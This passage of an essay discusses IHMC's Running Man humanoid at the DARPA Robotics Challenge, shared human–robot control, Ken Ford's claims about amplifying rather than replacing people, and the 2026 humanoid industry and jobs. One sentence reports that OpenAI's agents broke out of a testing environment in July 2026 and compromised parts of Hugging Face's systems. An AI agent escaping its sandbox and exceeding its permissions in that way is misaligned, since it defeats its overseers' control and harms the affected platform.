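Poor communications were probably not the main reason for the waiting. The robot was idle 66% of the time across the four tasks with a degraded connection, and 67% across the three with a good one (getting out of the vehicle, the door and the stairs). The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the team was especially careful on the stairs, but it suggests that the robot was mostly waiting for its operators to make decisions. At the Trials, the robot had moved only about 20% of the time, so the operators had become quicker relative to the machine, even though they were doing more of the planning.

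Spenko and colleagues estimated that a healthy adult could complete the course in under ten minutes. Four people working with a robot took five times as long. On an ordinary building site, that would be a poor way to amplify human ability, but the comparison matters less where radiation would keep people out.

The crew's judgement also prevented failures. Johnson and colleagues listed 19 errors over the two days that could have lost them second place, from an arm about to hit a door frame to false sensor readings from damaged parts. People or software, often together, dealt with 17 of them, and the other two led to the falls. The team compiled the list itself after the event, so it may be incomplete, but it includes mistakes by people as well as by the machine. In one case, a crew member said the wrong word and the others corrected it.

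### Supervised autonomy or puppetry?

*Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) quotes Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, calling the robots "mostly just puppets". That description fits the way people chose the robots' actions, but not the way Running Man walked, since it stayed upright through blackouts and corrected its own steps. Knight described IHMC's arrangement as a sliding scale, with a person making more of the decisions when the robot was stuck or a simulation predicted trouble.

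Other teams worked in much the same way. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues from the rival Atlas team WPI-CMU compared reports from many teams and concluded that no robot was fully autonomous or fully under manual control. All of the top six teams had made major operator errors. Atkeson and his colleagues came to see the operators as the source of both the robots' good performance and many of their failures.

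To prevent operator mistakes, WPI-CMU wanted interfaces with as few choices as possible, perhaps just a green button to go and a larger red one to stop. IHMC had given its operator more ways to intervene and relied on training to prevent mistakes. Its team practised several times a day in the last weeks before the finals. By Ford's idea of fit, WPI-CMU had the better approach here, because Running Man required far more training than the keyboard he had complained about.

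An independent study supports the general idea of sharing the work between operator and robot. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared each team's methods with its results. They found that balancing the abilities of operator and robot was among the features that helped performance. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few teams and their robots differed in many other ways.

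In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and their WPI-CMU colleagues also raised a harder objection, that a rescue robot is useless if people have to go in and rescue it. Their own Atlas scored seven points on each day, took almost the full hour on one run and never fell. In a place where nobody could safely pick it up, Running Man's first day would have ended on the concrete blocks.

### IHMC's humanoids since 2015

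IHMC kept working with Atlas for another year under its DARPA contract. One project dealt with footholds that support only part of the foot, such as the edge of a tilted block. After each step, the robot shifted its weight to detect which part of the sole had support, then balanced on that part, swinging its upper body if necessary. The robot thus took over some of the ground assessment from the operator.

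A second project reduced the operator's work more directly. Atlas found balls on the floor, walked to them and picked them up without step-by-step commands. The operator could still pause it, correct a footstep and let it continue from the same place. According to IHMC's final report, these results came from a laboratory with good lighting, flat floors and an undisturbed connection. Picking up a ball there is much easier than cutting a wall in Pomona. The team had won second place with shared control, but its long-term goal was for a robot to complete all the contest's tasks by itself.

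IHMC also adapted its walking software to other robots. NASA used it on its own humanoid, Valkyrie, to help teams competing in the agency's Space Robotics Challenge. The software handled balance, as it had on Atlas, and how much was left for people to decide depended on what each team built on top of it.

Robert Griffin, the first author of the paper on Mina v2, later took over IHMC's humanoid work. He had been on Team VALOR, whose robot scored no points in the 2015 finals, and then helped with the research on partial footholds. Under him, IHMC developed a new humanoid, Nadia, with the Pensacola company Boardwalk Robotics. An operator in a virtual-reality headset can move Nadia's arms by moving their own, which gives the operator more direct control than Carff had with his virtual arm. For jobs such as opening doors, Nadia can instead carry out a sequence of actions while the operator supervises.

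## Does a humanoid amplify people or replace them?

In interviews after the DRC, Ford explained why IHMC builds humanoids, but none of the interviews contains a full argument that such a robot amplifies people. A reader has to piece the case together from short remarks, some of them about AI in general.

### What Ford has said about robots

In the Florida Chamber of Commerce's *IHMC Founder Discusses Robots, Florida's Innovation Economy* (2015), Ford said the robot had a human form because of the places where it had to work. He said that although Japan was a world leader in robots, robots could not function at Fukushima because its stairways, ladders and tools were designed for people. He wanted to hasten the day when robots could "enter areas too dangerous for humans".

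Simon Cocking interviewed Ford for Irish Tech News the same year. Ford said that intelligent computers would become "our amplifiers and teammates" rather than our rivals, and that they already had. He was talking about computers, not robots. When Cocking asked about robots and employment, Ford replied that new technologies typically destroy entire categories of jobs while creating others. He could imagine "jobs" as we know them largely disappearing, while "work" continued in a changed form.

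Ford had been more reassuring some years before. Collie's profile *Smart Gadgets, Smarter Minds*, which is undated but predates IHMC's Ocala branch, quotes him as saying that the institute's projects would not "put anyone out of work", although their users might accomplish far more.

Ford told Cardé (2017), in *Amped Up*, an article for Tulane University's magazine, that IHMC was a reaction against attempts to build machines that behave indistinguishably from people, and that it was "not into building artificial humans". The neatest version of his position in the article, that IHMC is about amplifying people and not replacing them, is Cardé's paraphrase. In the closest direct quotation, Ford hopes that people will be "amplified, and not diminished", but he was talking about people who attend to their devices at the expense of one another.

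In the same article, Ford distinguished self-driving cars from autonomous ones and asked who would want an autonomous one. Computers physically control a self-driving car, he explained, but an autonomous car would also decide where to go. It might decide that he had drunk enough and take him for a pizza instead of a martini. By that distinction, Running Man was self-driving, because its software kept it upright while its operators chose what it did.

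Ford has dismissed warnings about dangerous machines. He told Collie that no machinery would "wake up one day and take over the world", because however smart people made it, it would go on doing the job it was built to do. After his 2017 induction into the Florida Inventors Hall of Fame, he told an Ocala magazine, in the short article *ai*, that nobody was trying to create a stand-alone reasoning machine with human traits. Neither remark has held up well. Several companies now build general reasoning systems. OpenAI's agents also strayed from their assigned job, though without "waking up", in July 2026, when they broke out of a testing environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

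Listeners have since asked Ford about these subjects on his podcast, *STEM-Talk*. In August 2026, he and Kernagis took a question about a warning of widespread joblessness signed by nearly 200 researchers and economists. In October, they took questions about the Hugging Face incident and about whether "agent" has lost its technical meaning. The show notes list the questions but not Ford's answers.

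### The human shape

Ford's comparison with flight raises an obvious objection to IHMC's humanoids. Would-be aviators failed as long as they copied birds, and building a robot with two arms, two legs and a head looks like the same mistake.

Ford's remarks about Fukushima are a good but partial answer. The aviators copied features that artificial flight did not need, whereas a robot that has to climb a ladder needs limbs of roughly human length, whatever anyone believes about intelligence. Ford and his co-authors mocked the complaint that aircraft do not land in trees, but a comparable ability does matter for a robot in a damaged power station, which has to move through a place built for people. His refusal to build artificial humans concerned their behaviour, not their shape.

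It is less clear how much of the human shape a robot needs. Ford described Atlas to the Florida Chamber as a walking robot without wheels. Two other robots completed the DRC course: KAIST's, which could kneel and roll on wheels, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which moved on tracks. All three needed arms at a useful height and a way to climb the stairs. Only Running Man depended on walking throughout, and it fell on the blocks and the stairs.

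Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, shares Ford's aim but rejects the humanoid. In "Human-Centered AI", a 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that the goal was to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency", and contrasted this with visions of humanoid robots and driverless cars that relieve people of their daily responsibilities. He expected future machines to be "supertools" and "active appliances" rather than teammates, Ford's word.

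Shneiderman's reasons, given in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, are that computers cannot be held responsible for what they do and that designers who think of a machine as a colleague tend to imitate people when they could be using what computers do better. One team designed a rescue robot to describe its camera images to the operators in text messages, although the operators would have learned more, and faster, from the pictures themselves. Shneiderman prefers "tele-bots", devices under human control that may still do a great deal automatically, such as NASA's Mars rovers. For rescue work, he thinks there are better designs than human-like ones, and notes that wheeled or tracked vehicles are typical. He also pointed to Honda's humanoid Asimo, which, according to Taylor's *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022), was a hit at trade shows but often struggled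 with basic practical tasks.

Running Man, whose footsteps Carff approved in advance, met most of Shneiderman's requirements and was a tele-bot in everything but its humanoid shape. CHIMP is the best evidence for Shneiderman's side on shape, because it combined tracks with arms and still finished a course built for people. But it took five minutes longer than Running Man, so the contest did not settle the question of shape.

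A robot built like a person can more easily learn from recordings of people, which now gives companies a reason for the human form that Ford did not mention. Figure, a Californian company, used a dataset of human behaviour to train robots for household tasks such as folding towels and making beds. The robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without that dataset, Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). The test compared training data, not bodies, so it is more direct evidence for imitating people's movements than for having their shape. It still counts against the flight comparison, because copying the natural example helped a great deal here.

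### Taking a person's place

A robot that enters a reactor building so that a worker doesn't have to has replaced the worker at that task. Ford saw this as the machine's purpose, so the slogan about amplifying people rather than replacing them is hard to take literally.

The best reply is that the work might otherwise not get done. If radiation keeps everyone out, a robot replaces nobody and extends the reach of the people outside. A robot does replace a worker who could have gone in at some risk to their health, but few people would consider that a loss.

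However, the worker who stays outside may not be the operator at the screen. The steam shovel, which Ford and Hayes used as a model in 1997, extended its driver's muscles but also replaced a gang of men who dug with spades. The same machine can therefore amplify one person and replace another. An exoskeleton avoids this problem because its wearer does the work. Someone who wears IHMC's Eva to clean up radioactive waste gains strength but still has to go in and face the radiation.

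Shneiderman argues that a home robot that clears the dinner table for an older person would erode that person's agency. He would rather build a small dishwasher into the table, so that people could slide their own plates into it. Replacement does harm when the person loses something worth keeping. Carrying plates may be part of running one's own home, but walking into a contaminated building at Fukushima has no such value to the person who does it. Still, the dinner table example is less clear than Shneiderman makes it, because a robot might leave an older person who cannot stand for long with more energy for other things.

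### A choice or a technical limit

Running Man had operators partly because its software was not capable enough to work without them. The team's long-term goal was a robot that could finish the course alone, so "amplification" may describe a stage in robot development more than a decision about what robots should be.

In *Cognitive Systems* (*AI Magazine*, 2017), Nirenburg offers a way to test this, though he uses Ford's vocabulary differently. Ford uses "prosthesis" for a device that replaces an ability its user lacks. Nirenburg calls a system a cognitive prosthesis if it is meant to replace people at a task, and orthotic if it is meant to help them do it. In his example, Google Translate is prosthetic because it produces a complete text by itself, which an editor may then correct. An orthotic system would translate the passages it could handle with confidence, then guide a human translator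 through the difficult ones and offer options.

Nirenburg observed that most prosthetic systems still needed people to produce a good final result. A person's involvement is therefore weak evidence that a machine amplifies people, since the person may only be correcting a machine that is not yet good enough to work alone. The test is whether the designers built the system for people and machines to work together.

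IHMC's software warned Carff of doubtful arm movements and left him to judge them, which is close to what Nirenburg wanted for translators. The engineers had also given Carff more of the planning for the finals, which made the robot somewhat less autonomous. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had seen the operator only as a stopgap.

Nirenburg's article also contains an answer to the objection. He thought orthotic systems were harder to build because they have to understand the people they work with. He expected designers to choose between the two kinds of system based on the application's needs once the components were good enough. Better robots would then make amplification a real choice for the first time. Ford's martini example gives one reason to choose amplification, since he would want to pick the destination however well the car drove.

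This leaves the person little to do. Someone who tells a robot to tidy the living room chooses the goal but does none of the tidying. If choosing the goal counts as amplification, then hiring a cleaner also amplifies the householder.

### Humanoids for sale in 2026

Over 100 companies make humanlike robots, according to Nautilus' *Are humanoid robots the end of human work*, but few of the machines do much work. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, Black reported in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (2026). Alex Zhou, the founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025. He told Bloomberg that only the low thousands were working and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026)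 cites his estimate along with the accounts of the American company Agility Robotics, which took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots.

Agility listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It has contracts to supply 1,000 of its Digit robots for three years at about $100,000 per robot per year. Nexithon Technologies says the order came from a single related party and that the robots will ship in 2027. Digit is meant to do several jobs in the same space as human workers. If it meets a safety problem it cannot interpret, it puts down its load and squats. The people around it can use a tablet to make an emergency stop or override it manually, but unlike Carff, they do not plan its movements.

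Black writes that when other humanoids dance and do backflips in videos, someone is usually controlling them remotely, unless the movements are preprogrammed. In October 2026 the carmaker Faraday Future showed an $89,000 humanoid to visitors in a New York park. An operator controlled it remotely while the developers collected data for future applications, according to International Business Times UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). Unlike Carff in Pomona, an operator whose movements become training data may be helping to build a robot that needs no operator.

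Boston Dynamics, which built IHMC's Atlas and now belongs to Hyundai, also plans to manufacture humanoids on a large scale for industrial work (Pearl, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, 2026).

Some of IHMC's own roboticists moved into this industry. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*, Figure hired engineers from IHMC and elsewhere, and Jerry Pratt, who had led IHMC's team in the DRC, became its chief technology officer. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, talks differently from Ford. *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying "We're building a new species here", and the headline describes his vision as one of replacing manual labour.

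Pratt has since left Figure and holds the same post at Persona AI, a Houston company founded in 2024, according to The Robot Report. Persona's plans are much closer to IHMC's. The company says its humanoids will use standard welding torches, grinders and power tools in places built to human scale, which is Ford's 2015 argument applied to shipyards and steelworks. Michael Perry, its head of commercial strategy, says in Byun's *From shipyards to steel* (2026) that the company wants the robot to walk by itself in 2027 field tests while people direct it remotely. Carff and Running Man divided the work in roughly the same way. Persona is also recording how people move at a Louisiana steel fabricator as part of a pilot project. Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency behind the pilot, says the robots will work alongside skilled tradespeople (*State of Louisiana and Persona AI Launch Humanoid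 Pilot at SSE Steel*).

### Fewer workers for the same work

A robot that amplifies its operator may still put other people out of work. The number who lose work depends on the robot's speed relative to a worker's, *s*, and the share of the time it needs an operator's attention, *a*. One operator can look after at most 1/*a* robots, which together do the work of *s*/*a* people.

On its second day in the DRC, Running Man took about five times as long as a healthy adult would have and stood waiting for its operators 65% of the time. Even if one operator could have run it alone and spent the other 35% of the time on other robots, that operator would have done only about 0.3 of one person's work (0.2/0.65), and the crew had four members. It was no threat to jobs on an ordinary building site. But if, to take invented numbers, a robot worked at half a person's speed and needed attention 5% of the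 time, one operator could run 20 robots and do the work of ten people. Employment would then hold up only if customers wanted ten times as much of that work.

Companies usually answer that there are no workers to replace. Perry argues that humanoids could ease acute labour shortages in shipbuilding and steelmaking. Baeza Garcia reported in *Ex-Tesla engineer plans AI robot to replace European retirees in workforce* (2026) that a former Tesla engineer is developing a humanoid called Northstar to take over from Europeans who retire. A robot that fills a vacancy doesn't immediately put anyone out of a job. But shortages tend to push up wages, so the remaining workers may miss out on higher pay.

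Ford's early assurance to Collie does not answer the objection, because when tools help people get far more done, every job survives only if there is far more to do. His 2015 answer to Cocking is more consistent with this, since it allows for large-scale job losses, but it does not explain how people would earn a living from the "work" that continues.
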